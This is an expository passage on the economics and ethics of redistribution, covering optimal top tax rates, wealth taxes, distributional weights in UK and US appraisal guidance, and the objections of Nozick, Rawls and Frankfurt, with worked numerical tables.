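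If rank matters, the spread of incomes also affects how much a raise improves wellbeing. In an equal country many people have similar incomes, so even a small raise lets someone overtake many others. *Inequality and Social Rank* finds that income increases raise life satisfaction more in more equal countries. It also uses the estimate of 1.26 to simulate taking a quarter of the income of the richest tenth in an unequal country and sharing it among the poorest tenth. In the simulation, the wellbeing of the poorest rises by about 11 percent and that of the richest falls by about 1 percent. The direction is expected, but the percentages depend on the formula's zero point for wellbeing, which is arbitrary.

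Studies that compare whole countries have often failed to find that inequality lowers average wellbeing, perhaps partly because its effects on different people cancel out. *Economic inequality is not "bad for everyone", new research shows* (University of Leicester, 2025) describes a study of wealthy countries from 1990 to 2019 by the sociologist David Bartram. When inequality rose, people with higher incomes became more satisfied with their lives, people with lower incomes became less satisfied, and the average fell only slightly.

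## How much redistribution survives its costs

The examples so far assumed that all the money taken from the richer person reaches the poorer one. In practice, some of it is lost on the way.

### The leaky bucket

In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost to administration, and some is lost because people work and save less. Okun imagined taxing each family in the richest 5 percent $4,000, enough to give $1,000 to every family in the poorest fifth if nothing leaked. He asked readers how big a leak they would accept, and said he would accept up to 60 percent.

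Diminishing marginal utility lets us calculate how much of a transfer can be lost before total utility falls. If η is 1 and one person has ten times the income of the other, a small transfer to the poorer person raises total utility as long as less than 90 percent is lost. In the £1,000 example, the poorer person must receive more than about £100. For other values of η, the limit at the same income ratio is 1 − 10^(−η), which is 68 percent at 0.5 and 99 percent at 2.

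This limit applies only to small transfers, because the gap between the two people's incomes narrows as money moves. Suppose 80 percent of every pound leaks. Taking £1,000 from the richer person adds £200 to the poorer one's income, and the gain in utility is about twice the loss. But taking £100,000 halves the richer person's income, from £200,000 to £100,000, and doubles the poorer person's, from £20,000 to £40,000. On the logarithmic curve these two changes cancel, so total utility is unchanged even though £80,000 has been lost.

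Total utility is highest when the richer person loses as much utility from the last pound taken as the poorer person gains from the part of it they receive.

| Share that leaks | Best amount to take | Richer person ends with | Poorer person ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £90,000 | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| 25% | £86,700 | £113,300 | £85,000 |
| 50% | £80,000 | £120,000 | £60,000 |
| 80% | £50,000 | £150,000 | £30,000 |
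| 90% | £0 | £200,000 | £20,000 |

If there is any leak, the best policy leaves some inequality. Real leaks also tend to grow as taxes rise, which the table does not reflect.

In a 2007 blog post reprinted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the economist Robert Waldmann accepted the usual view that redistribution reduces output, then listed ways in which it might not. If very poor people would otherwise turn to robbery, the rich may gain from taxing each other to reduce poverty. High taxes may also persuade a talented person to do something useful instead of lobbying for subsidies. Waldmann also included Pigou's point about the pleasure of being richer than others. He said economists usually rule these effects out for convenience, but he did not claim they are large enough to offset the losses from redistribution.

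### What the state cannot see

The British economist James Mirrlees worked out how much a utilitarian government should redistribute in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971). In his model, everyone has the same utility function, which rises with consumption and falls with work, but people differ in skill and so in what they can earn per hour. The government wants to maximize total utility, though Mirrlees also allowed for extra concern for people with less. It can see what each person earns, but not how skilled they are or how hard they work.

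If the planner could observe each person's skill, it could tax people on what they are able to earn. Nobody could lower this tax by working less, so redistribution would cause no loss of efficiency. In a simple version of the model, the planner would give everyone the same consumption and make the skilled work longer, leaving the skilled worse off than the unskilled.

The state can't see how skilled people are, so skilled people can pass for unskilled ones. Suppose a surgeon earns £200,000 and a cleaner £20,000, both working full time. If the state gives each of them half of their combined earnings, the surgeon can work a tenth of the hours, earn £20,000 and appear no more skilled than the cleaner. The two would then have only £20,000 each.

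The planner therefore has to leave the surgeon enough to make full-time work worthwhile. Let utility be ln c − h, where c is consumption and h is the fraction of full-time hours worked, and suppose only these two levels of earnings are possible. The surgeon works full time if ln c_s − 1 is at least ln c_p − 0.1, where c_s is her consumption and c_p the cleaner's. This means she must consume at least 2.46 times as much as he does. The most equal division of the £220,000 that keeps her working full time gives her about £156,400 and him £63,600, which more than triples his income.

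Mirrlees had expected his analysis to support high tax rates, but it did not. In most of his numerical examples, the state took less than 40 percent of each extra pound earned. Later economists attributed much of the reason for these low rates to his assumption about how skills are distributed, which left fewer people with very high incomes than there really are.

### The tax rate on the highest incomes

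In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a simple formula for the best tax rate on top incomes from the same theory:

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

- τ is the share of an extra pound of top earnings that all taxes together take.
- g is the value of an extra pound to a top earner, relative to the value of a pound of tax revenue. At g = 0, the government cares about top earners only as a source of revenue.
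- a measures how far top incomes extend above the threshold where the top rate starts. It equals their average divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold.
- e is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share that people keep of an extra pound rises by one percent.

Suppose the threshold is £150,000 and people above it earn £450,000 on average. Then a is 450/300, or 1.5, which is also roughly the figure for the United States. Let e be 0.25 and the current rate 50 percent. If the rate goes up by one point and nobody reacts, each top earner pays 1 percent of £300,000, or £3,000 more. But they now keep 49p of an extra pound instead of 50p, a fall of 2 percent, so they report 0.5 percent less income, or £2,250. The state loses about half of that in tax, which offsets about £1,125 of the £3,000.

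| Top rate before the increase | Share of the extra revenue that leaks |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 73% | 100% |

If g is 0 and e is 0.25, the formula gives a rate of 73 percent, since 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.25) is 0.727. Raising the rate above that brings in less money. If e is 0.5 instead, the formula gives 57 percent.

The leak here is lost tax revenue, not lost earnings. A lawyer who turns down work because of the tax loses the fee but gains an evening at home, and at the margin she values the two about equally. Counting all her lost earnings as a loss of wellbeing would overstate the harm.

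The value of g depends on η. If the revenue goes to people with a tenth of the top earners' income, g is about 0.1 when η is 1 and 0.5 when η is 0.3.

| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 87% | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| g = 0.1 | 86% | 71% | 55% | 38% |
| g = 0.5 | 77% | 57% | 40% | 25% |

Raising η from 1 to much higher values hardly changes the best rate, because g is already close to zero at η = 1. For top incomes, e usually matters more than the exact value of η.

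### How strongly top earners respond

In 2012 Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz reviewed the American research and put the best estimates of e between 0.12 and 0.40. Carina Neisser surveyed 1,720 estimates from 61 studies in 2021 and found that results depend heavily on method and context, and that researchers report them selectively. For top British earners, Mike Brewer, Saez and Andrew Shephard estimated an e of 0.46 in 2010. With their a of 1.67, this implies that revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 57 percent. In the 2025–26 tax year, income tax and national insurance already took about 54 percent of each extra pound an employer spent on employing a top earner, and VAT took a further share when the earner spent the rest. On these figures, Britain had little room to raise more money by increasing top tax rates.

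But e depends partly on the design of the tax system, because much of the response to a higher rate is avoidance. Before Britain introduced a 50 percent rate in April 2010, people brought forward £16 billion to £18 billion of income to escape it, according to the tax authority. Such shifts make e look larger in the first year than it is later. A government can lower e by closing loopholes, so a high estimate may be a reason to reform the tax before deciding on the rate.

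Migration matters more when the territory is smaller. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu studied California's 2012 tax increase, which raised top rates by up to three percentage points. Some top earners left and others reported less income, which together cost the state roughly half of the expected revenue. However, Cristobal Young and colleagues found in 2016 that people in the United States earning over a million dollars a year moved between states less often than the general population. Someone who moves from California to Texas also still pays federal taxes and still produces something, so California's loss overstates the loss to the country.

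A more serious objection is that the formula counts only the tax the state loses when a top earner does less. If an inventor gives up, everyone who would have used the invention loses too. In *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022), the economist Charles Jones showed that counting this loss can lower the best top rate considerably. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues found that in twentieth-century America, higher taxes reduced the number of inventions and affected where inventors worked. Alexander Bell and colleagues argue that lower taxes would do little to attract people to inventing, since the rewards go to a few very successful inventors, who would still be very rich after tax.

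Top earners can also gain at other people's expense, for instance when a chief executive bargains for a larger share of the firm's profits. If higher taxes discourage such bargaining, the money goes to someone else instead of disappearing. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva calculated in 2014 that with an e of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from bargaining, the best top rate is 83 percent instead of 57.

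Evidence on overall growth has not settled the matter. David Hope and Julian Limberg compared 18 rich countries over five decades and found that major tax cuts for the rich increased the top 1 percent's share of income but had no significant effect on GDP or unemployment. But countries' growth varies for so many reasons that a study like this could miss a modest effect, which would still add up over decades. Most estimates of e could also miss long-run effects, because they come from studies that follow people for only a few years and can't show whether fewer of them will train as surgeons or start companies. These estimates support top tax rates of roughly 55 to 75 percent if long-run responses resemble short-run ones, and lower rates if long-run responses are much larger.

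### Taxing wealth

A wealth tax takes a share of what people own each year. In *Calls for a Wealth Tax Aren't About Good Economics*, published in the Chicago Booth Review in November 2026, the economist John Cochrane criticises a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna that would tax billionaires' wealth at 5 percent a year. For an investor who earns 10 percent, a 5 percent wealth tax takes as much as a 50 percent tax on the return. An investor who earns 5 percent loses the entire return, and one who earns nothing still pays. The wealth tax would be in addition to taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains.

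Cochrane considers it paradoxical that a wealth tax takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones. In *Use It or Lose It* (2023), Fatih Guvenen and colleagues treat this as an advantage over a tax on capital income. In their model, it moves wealth from people who use it badly to people who use it well, which makes the economy more productive. They are right if high returns come from skill, but high returns can also come from luck or monopoly power, which are poor reasons for a lower tax.

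A wealth tax also reaches gains that an income tax misses. If a founder's shares rise by $1 billion and she doesn't sell them, she usually owes no income tax on the gain. In 2025 Akcan Balkir, Saez, Danny Yagan and Gabriel Zucman matched the richest Americans on the Forbes list to their tax returns. They estimated that the 400 or so richest paid 24 percent of their income in tax between 2018 and 2020, counting their share of company profits as income and company taxes as tax. The population as a whole paid 30 percent, and people with the highest earnings from work paid 45 percent. These figures are a strong case for taxing the very rich more, but a government could do that without a wealth tax, by taxing gains when owners die or borrow against their shares.

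Cochrane's main objection is that billionaires have put most of their wealth into companies, so using it for social spending lowers investment and raises consumption dollar for dollar. This eventually lowers productivity and wages. Foreign investors could fill the gap, but they would want a return. The objection matters for total wellbeing because a billionaire who loses 5 percent of her wealth may not change how she lives. Her loss of utility is then tiny, whatever η is, and the main loss falls on whoever would have benefited from the investment. The effect depends on how the state uses the money, since spending it on research or on reducing government debt need not lower investment overall.

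The tax also weakens the incentive to save, although people who want a certain sum for their retirement may save more to make up for it. Marius Ring found that Norwegian households exposed to higher wealth taxes saved more. Most of them were far from being billionaires, so we can't infer much from his result about Cochrane's example of the young Elon Musk deciding whether to risk his first fortune on cars and rockets.

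Avoidance is probably the biggest practical problem. Private companies are hard to value, and owners can hide wealth in trusts and complex structures. Cochrane points to the American estate tax, which nominally takes 40 percent of large fortunes once a generation, or about 1 percent a year. He cites Balkir and colleagues, who found that it collects only 0.03 to 0.04 percent a year from the fortunes on the Forbes list. In Switzerland, where people declare their own financial wealth, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting the tax rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent within six years. Defenders of wealth taxes reply that exemptions and weak reporting make this avoidance possible, and that better laws could fix both. Cochrane answers that audits can't stop legal avoidance, which is true under present law, but the defenders are proposing to change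 the law.

In October 2025, France's National Assembly rejected a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on fortunes above €100 million. Zucman, who designed the tax, expected it to raise about €20 billion a year, while several other economists expected closer to €5 billion because of avoidance and emigration. That July, the French government's Council of Economic Analysis had estimated that higher taxes on capital would drive only a small fraction of the wealthiest abroad, with effects on output and jobs well below 1 percent. But its evidence came from smaller reforms, and a tax of 2 percent a year can take half of a cautious investor's return.

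A one-off tax on existing wealth, like the one Californian voters rejected in November 2026, should in theory leak less, because people cannot undo their past saving. But this holds only if they did not see the tax coming and believe it won't happen again, so Bentham's worry about alarm among people with property applies here too. Mazzucato (2026), in *Taxing Wealth Makes Sense, But It Won't Fix Our Economy*, supports taxing wealth but prefers "pre-distribution", which means designing the economy so that more people share in its gains from the start. If that worked, the state would need to redistribute less, though changing who gains from a market also affects incentives.

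### Weights in government appraisals

Governments also affect who gets what when they build roads or regulate factories. Officials usually judge these policies by adding up their benefits and costs in money, which counts every pound equally, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does. Distributional weights correct for this by giving more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer person. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of utility whoever receives it.

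In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the government's manual for appraising projects, gives the formula

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

Both incomes are household incomes adjusted for the number of people they support. The exponent is the Treasury's estimate of η. Weighting is optional, but officials who use weights must show the unweighted results beside the weighted ones. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition's stronger encouragement to use weights. British officials rarely used them between 2016 and 2020, and then mainly for policies that transferred income.

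Suppose the national median household income is £36,000 and the government has £10 million to improve transport in a city. A bus scheme would bring benefits worth £8 million to households with incomes of £18,000, and a rail scheme would bring £15 million to households with incomes of £72,000. Households with the median income would pay for either scheme. A pound has a weight of 2^1.3, or 2.46, for bus passengers, 0.41 for rail passengers and 1 for taxpayers.

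| Exponent | Bus benefits | Bus, net of cost | Rail benefits | Rail, net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | £8.0m | −£2.0m | £15.0m | +£5.0m |
| 0.3 | £9.8m | −£0.2m | £12.2m | +£2.2m |
| 1.25 | £19.0m | +£9.0m | £6.3m | −£3.7m |
| 1.3 (Green Book) | £19.7m | +£9.7m | £6.1m | −£3.9m |
| 1.4 (United States, 2023) | £21.1m | +£11.1m | £5.7m | −£4.3m |

The rail scheme is better without weights, and the bus scheme is better with the Green Book's weights. The bus scheme is better at any η above about 0.45, so officials don't need a precise value to choose between the two. But they do need to know who pays, because if the £10 million came from households with £72,000, its weighted cost would be only £4.1 million, and the rail scheme would pass too.

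The Treasury also uses η to discount future benefits, because an extra pound will be worth less to people in the future if they are richer. In early 2026, however, its discounting guidance used an η of 1.0, not the 1.3 it used for weights. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 for both discounting and weights and considered anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. The government then lowered its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, as the University of York reported. When HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026, it described the update as a change to discounting and did not mention the weights. Lowering η from 1.3 to 1.25 would in any case make little difference in the example.

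The United States adopted weights and then dropped them. Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on how to appraise regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Office issued a new version on 9 November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024. It allowed agencies to calculate weights with the same kind of formula as the Green Book, using an exponent of 1.4. This version was withdrawn in a memo that the White House dates to 12 February 2025, and the 2003 version, which has no such weights, is back in force.

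Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objected that the Office had substituted its own view of distribution for the public's. Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the draft for the Office, warned in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a single weighted figure conflates whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs with whether it helps the right people. He recommended showing the unweighted result first, describing separately who gains and who loses, and leaving politicians to weigh the two. He also doubted that there was much evidence for diminishing marginal utility, or that the principle applied across different people.

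Cordes is right that readers should be able to see both the weighted and unweighted results, and the British rules require this. The happiness surveys make his doubt about the evidence less convincing, although comparing different people requires an extra assumption. Reading the unweighted total or the Kaldor–Hicks test as a measure of wellbeing also requires one.

Weights also have practical problems. Cordes notes that a factory may pass the cost of a pollution rule on to its workers or customers, so officials can easily apply weights to the wrong people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth acknowledges that weights become very high at very low incomes. With an exponent of 1.3, a pound counts about 20 times as much for a household with a tenth of the median income as for one at the median, and about 400 times as much for one with a hundredth. A student living on savings, or a mistake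 in the income data, could then determine the result.

### Weights from the tax system

The government could also build the railway and help poorer households with cash. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), by the American economist Nathaniel Hendren, bases its weights on what this would cost. Using American tax returns, Hendren estimated that richer people lose roughly $1.50 to $2, including the leak, when the state gives poorer people another dollar through the tax system. He therefore gives a dollar of benefit to the poor 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a dollar to the rich. The Green Book's formula gives a much larger ratio, valuing a pound to the bus passengers about six times as highly as a pound to the rail passengers.

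Suppose it costs the richer households £1.70 to get £1 to the poorer ones. The government could build the railway and raise taxes on its passengers enough to give the poorer households £8 million, as much as the bus would have been worth to them. This would cost the rail passengers £13.6 million of their £15 million benefit. They would still be £1.4 million better off than with the bus scheme, and the poorer households would be no worse off. If it cost £2 to get £1 to the poorer households, the payment would cost the passengers £16 million, more than they gain from the railway, and the bus would be better.

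Hendren's weights therefore show which project is the cheaper way to help the poor, without comparing utilities. Economists call them inverse-optimum weights because they are the weights a government would need to hold for the existing tax schedule to be the best one. But if the government builds the railway and never pays the poorer households, they get nothing, which is the old weakness of the Kaldor–Hicks test. The weights also can't be used to argue that taxes should be higher or lower, since they take the current schedule as given, including whatever effects lobbying and accident had on it.

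### Weights that reflect fairness

In the utilitarian version of the top-rate formula, g depends only on how much an extra pound adds to a person's utility. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Saez and Stantcheva let g depend on other things that people care about, such as whether someone became rich through work or luck, or whether a person on benefits is able to work. A government with such weights approves a small tax reform if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. In Saez and Stantcheva's online survey, respondents thought a family that earned its income by working long hours deserved a tax break more than one that earned the same in fewer hours at higher pay. They also ranked disabled people who could not work as the most deserving of benefits, and people who were not looking for work as the least.

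Itai Sher showed in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 that judging reforms this way leads to contradictions unless the weights have a utilitarian structure. Each small reform can look like an improvement even though a series of them leads back to the starting point. Suppose a planner gives double weight to people who work long hours. Omar and Priya both work normal hours, so each starts with a weight of 1.

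1. A change in Omar's taxes leads him to work longer. His extra pay exactly makes up for his lost free time, and the extra tax he pays just covers the cost of the change. Nobody gains or loses, so the planner is indifferent, but Omar's weight is now 2.

2. The state takes £150 from Priya to give Omar £100, and the rest leaks away. The planner counts a gain of 200 and a loss of 150, and approves.

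3. The state reverses the first change. Omar goes back to normal hours and is no better or worse off for it, so the planner is again indifferent. His weight returns to 1.

4. The state abolishes the transfer. Priya gains £150 and Omar loses £100, and the planner approves again.

Everyone is now back where they began, but the planner has approved two improvements and no losses. A utilitarian cannot count both steps as improvements, because each is judged by its effect on total utility, which must return to its original value when everyone returns to their original position.

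Saez and Stantcheva's weights can still describe what people think about one small reform at a time. But a government choosing among whole tax systems could find that its answer depends on the order in which it considers them. Sher concludes that we cannot in general capture broader moral values just by changing how much each person's gains count in the utilitarian sum. Someone who believes that hard work earns a claim to income, for example, needs a theory of what people are entitled to.

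## Whether a larger total of wellbeing is reason enough

Suppose the first five premises are true, so that moving £1,000 from the person with £200,000 to the person with £20,000 would raise total utility, meaning total wellbeing. This is a prediction about the transfer's effect, and as the philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740, statements about what is the case do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. The argument therefore still needs a premise about what matters.

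Utilitarians hold that the right policy is whichever makes total wellbeing largest. A weaker claim is that a larger total is one reason for a policy, which other reasons can outweigh. Most people seem to accept the weaker claim. Caviola and Greene write in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most people think it good to have more happiness and less suffering in the world, but also value other things for their own sake.

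A burglar who took £1,000 from the richer person and left it on the poorer one's doorstep would move the same money as the tax. Most of us think the burglar would be wrong to do this. Utilitarians can explain this by the side effects, since burglary frightens people more than a tax with published rules does. Critics think the explanation is simply that the money belonged to the richer person.

### Nozick on holdings and forced labour

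Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have rights which nobody may violate, however much good the violation would do. He called these rights side constraints. They limit what anyone, including the state, may do in pursuit of a goal.

On his theory, a person is entitled to a holding if they acquired it without wronging anyone, or received it by gift or trade from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on how it came about, not on how much each person has or how much wellbeing it produces.

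Nozick asked readers to start from whatever distribution they consider fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. (The textbook chapter *Libertarianism* uses Michael Jordan instead.) The distribution no longer matches the one the reader considered fair, even though everyone spent only their own money. To maintain the original distribution, the state would have to keep interfering with what people choose to do.

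A utilitarian does not object to the ticket sales, because each fan valued the game at more than 25 cents. But taxing some of the $250,000 afterwards may raise total wellbeing again, and Chamberlain did not agree to the tax. One reply is that the fans did not agree that he should keep all the money. They bought their tickets in a country with an income tax, and if the law creates property, he owned only what was left after tax. Nozick's argument depends on property rights that exist before any law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that he admitted he had no precise theory of their moral basis, though he did offer an argument for them, discussed below.

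Nozick also attacked income tax directly: "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor." If our richer person works 2,000 hours a year, she earns £100 an hour, and a tax of £1,000 takes what she earns in ten hours. Unlike a forced labourer, though, she can work less and pay less. Nozick anticipated this objection in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reproduces. Some people prefer free time to extra goods, and others prefer the goods. He asked why the state may seize the second group's goods to help the needy if it may not seize the first group's leisure.

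This is a good question, but it does not show that income tax is forced labour. In the theory of taxation, the closest thing to forced labour is the ideal tax that Mirrlees's planner would use if it could see people's skills. A surgeon would owe the same amount however little she worked, so she might have to operate just to pay it. Under an income tax, she can choose to work less and owe less, which is why some of the money is lost in redistribution.

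The comparison of taxation to forced labour also seems to apply to taxes that Nozick accepted. He wanted a minimal state to provide police, courts and defence, and *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* points out that he allowed whatever taxes it requires. A tax that takes ten hours' earnings takes the same amount whether it pays for police or pensions. Nozick could answer that everyone who pays for the police is also protected by them. But people with little property may get less protection than they pay for, and he did not think that benefiting the taxpayer justifies a tax in general. The article suggests that his arguments, applied consistently, might rule out even the minimal state's taxes. According to Salsman, Nozick later amended his view of taxation as forced labour and endorsed inheritance taxes, though in 2001 Nozick described the rumours that he had abandoned libertarianism as "much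 exaggerated".

Nozick's theory may also permit a good deal of redistribution. Much of the world's property has at some point been taken through conquest, slavery or fraud, so his principle for correcting past injustices applies to it. Because nobody can trace all the claims, Nozick suggested that a society might roughly correct these injustices by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. He also left open whether rights hold even when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. If they do not, a starving person may have a claim on the rich that someone who merely has less money does not.

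If rights like these exist, the strong premise is false. Someone who holds only the weaker premise can accept that the richer person has a claim to her £1,000 and still ask how strong that claim is. Nozick thinks it outweighs almost anything, but this is the part of his view he did least to establish.

### Rawls on separate persons

Going to the dentist is sensible because a little pain now prevents more pain later. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as if one person's loss and another's gain belonged to the same individual. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Unlike the dentist's patient, the person who pays the £1,000 gets nothing in return for the sacrifice.

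The objection applies to some utilitarians more than others. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that many arguments for utilitarianism do not reason from a single person to a society. A utilitarian can start from the claim that everyone's wellbeing matters equally and treat going to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. To rule this out, Rawls has to hold that a cost can be balanced against a benefit only within one life, which is close to what he was trying to prove.

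If he is right that the uncompensated loser has a complaint, then anyone who wants to tax the rich for the sake of the poor faces the same complaint, including Rawls. His difference principle allows inequalities in income and similar goods only if they benefit the worst-off group. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of every pound leaks away, a utilitarian state would take £50,000 from the person with £200,000. If we care only about the income of whoever has less, the state should go on until it has taken £150,000 and both have £50,000. The richer person loses three times as much as under utilitarianism and gets no more compensation.

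Nozick began from almost the same criticism of utilitarianism as Rawls but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that there is no social entity that benefits from a sacrifice, only "different individual people, with their own individual lives", and that respecting them means not using one for another's benefit. For Rawls, respecting separate persons means adopting principles that all of them would accept if they did not know their position in society. The separateness of persons therefore cannot settle the question of redistribution by itself, since Nozick used it to defend a minimal state and Rawls used it to defend a policy more generous to the poor than Pigou's.

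Another version of the objection is about adding up small benefits. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, Jones is in severe pain after an accident in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match. It seems wrong to leave him there for an hour, however many people are watching. But refusing to add up small benefits has strange results too. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined choosing between giving one person another year of life and giving a million people another minute each. Giving the year sounds better, but if a community of a million people faced this choice once for each member, always choosing the year would give everyone one more year, while always choosing the minutes would give everyone nearly two.

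The case for taxing one billionaire to give a pound to each of a billion very poor people also depends on adding up small benefits. Parfit thought we should help Jones first because he is so much worse off than the viewers. That reason explains the example without ruling out this kind of tax.

### Desert

Entitlement and desert are different. An heir may be entitled to a fortune without having done anything to deserve it. But many people oppose redistribution because they think the rich have earned what they have, or that some of the poor have not earned help.

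To see whether desert matters apart from the effects of rewarding it, suppose two neighbours have £20,000 each and would benefit equally from another £1,000. One works sixty hours a week at a low wage, and the other works twenty hours at a higher one. If nobody will hear about the gift, so that it cannot encourage or discourage work, a utilitarian has no preference about who gets it. Many people would give it to the first neighbour, as the respondents in Saez and Stantcheva's survey probably would have. Utilitarians can reply that we learned to reward effort because doing so usually does good, and that we keep the habit even here, where it does none. That may be how the habit arose, but it doesn't show that the hard-working neighbour deserves no more than the other.

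Market incomes follow desert only loosely, which is a bigger difficulty for opponents of redistribution. Pay depends on scarce talents, on parents and on what other people happen to want. Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family that taught them to make an effort. Nozick answered that what underlies desert need not itself be deserved "all the way down", and he seems right, because otherwise nobody could deserve praise for anything. But even if effort creates desert, a care worker on the minimum wage may deserve more than she gets, and the owner of a well-placed plot of land may deserve less. Desert would then support a transfer from the landowner to the care worker.

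To act on desert, the state would have to know who deserves what. Vaubel (2018), in *Justifications for Redistribution*, quotes John Stuart Mill's view that private charity can give more to the deserving, while the state "must act by general rules". Mill concluded that the state owes subsistence to the deserving poor and can give no less to the undeserving. So desert may be a reason to limit what the state attempts, but it is a weak defence of the existing distribution.

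### Frankfurt on thresholds and having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt questioned the argument's first premise as well as its aim. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he denied that each further unit of money must bring less utility than the last. Someone may save for months to buy one thing they badly want, and the final dollar then does more for them than any earlier one, as with Bernoulli's prisoner. Frankfurt called this crossing a utility threshold.

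Equal shares can be disastrous when people need a minimum amount to survive. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need five units of a resource to live, and there are only forty units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thought this supported his doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that it matters whether people have enough, not, in itself, whether they have equal amounts. According to the doctrine, when resources are scarce, as many people as possible should have enough.

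Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, shows that this rule does not save the eight. Frankfurt used "enough" to mean enough to be reasonably content, and he explicitly denied that people on the edge of survival have it. Chung gives the ten people different thresholds for contentment: 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units. The first six add up to exactly 40, so making as many people as possible content means satisfying six and letting four die, although eight could have lived.

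A utilitarian does not automatically save eight either. Suppose survival is worth 1, contentment adds a further s, and units that cross no threshold add nothing.

| Use of the 40 units | Survivors | Content | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units to each of eight people | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6, 6, 6 and 7 units to four people, and 5 to each of three others | 7 | 4 | 7 + 4s |
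| 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 units to six people | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6s |

Saving eight gives the largest total wellbeing only if contentment adds less than a quarter of the value of bare survival. If it adds more than half, the utilitarian agrees with Frankfurt's rule and lets four people die. Chung argues that the doctrine of sufficiency must give priority to more urgent needs to avoid this result. Utilitarians who want to be sure of saving the eight need something similar.

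Thresholds weaken the case for taxes and benefits less, because a government's policies affect many people with different thresholds. Suppose 1,000 poor households are each saving for something important, and the amounts they still need are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000. A payment of £100 to each household lets about 100 of them reach their goal. The average benefit of a pound is therefore smooth even though no individual's utility curve is, and it falls with income if rich people have fewer important thresholds left to cross. The happiness surveys measure this average and found that it falls.

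The averaging works less well if nearly all poor people are far below their thresholds. Karelis (1986) also rejected Bernoulli's curve, and his book *The Persistence of Poverty* (2007) compares poverty to having several bee stings. Soothing one hardly helps while the others still hurt, but soothing the last brings real relief. If poverty is like that, small payments to many people may achieve little, and the state should give larger sums to fewer people. This could partly explain why some American cash trials had disappointing results, though the payments in Malawi were also modest and did improve people's lives.

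Frankfurt's other claim, that equality has no value in itself, does not undermine Bentham's or Pigou's case, because they wanted more equal incomes for the wellbeing these would produce. A utilitarian also accepts an unequal division when equality would kill everyone. Frankfurt did not oppose policies to reduce inequality and insisted that his arguments had no political implications, according to a review of his 2015 book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

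### Priority to the worse off, and equality for its own sake

People who want to help the poor may have any of three reasons. Utilitarians expect a pound to do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit described a second view, now called prioritarianism, which says that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even if the benefit is no larger. The third is egalitarianism, which *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* defines as the view that inequality is bad in itself, apart from its effects on wellbeing.

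*The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) uses two distributions to distinguish the first view from the others. In one, 1,000 people all have a wellbeing of 45. In the other, 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. These numbers measure wellbeing, not money, so they already reflect the falling value of extra money.

A prioritarian replaces the sum of utilities with the sum of f(u), where f rises more and more slowly as u increases. The American legal scholar Matthew Adler, who has developed the view in most detail, uses a family of such functions that includes the square root and the logarithm. The table adds two more distributions.

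| Distribution | Average wellbeing | Average of √u | Average of ln u | Gap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 45 | 45 | 6.71 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Half at 80, half at 20 | 50 | 6.71 | 3.69 | 60 |
| Everyone at 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.91 | 0 |
| Everyone at 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 3.00 | 0 |

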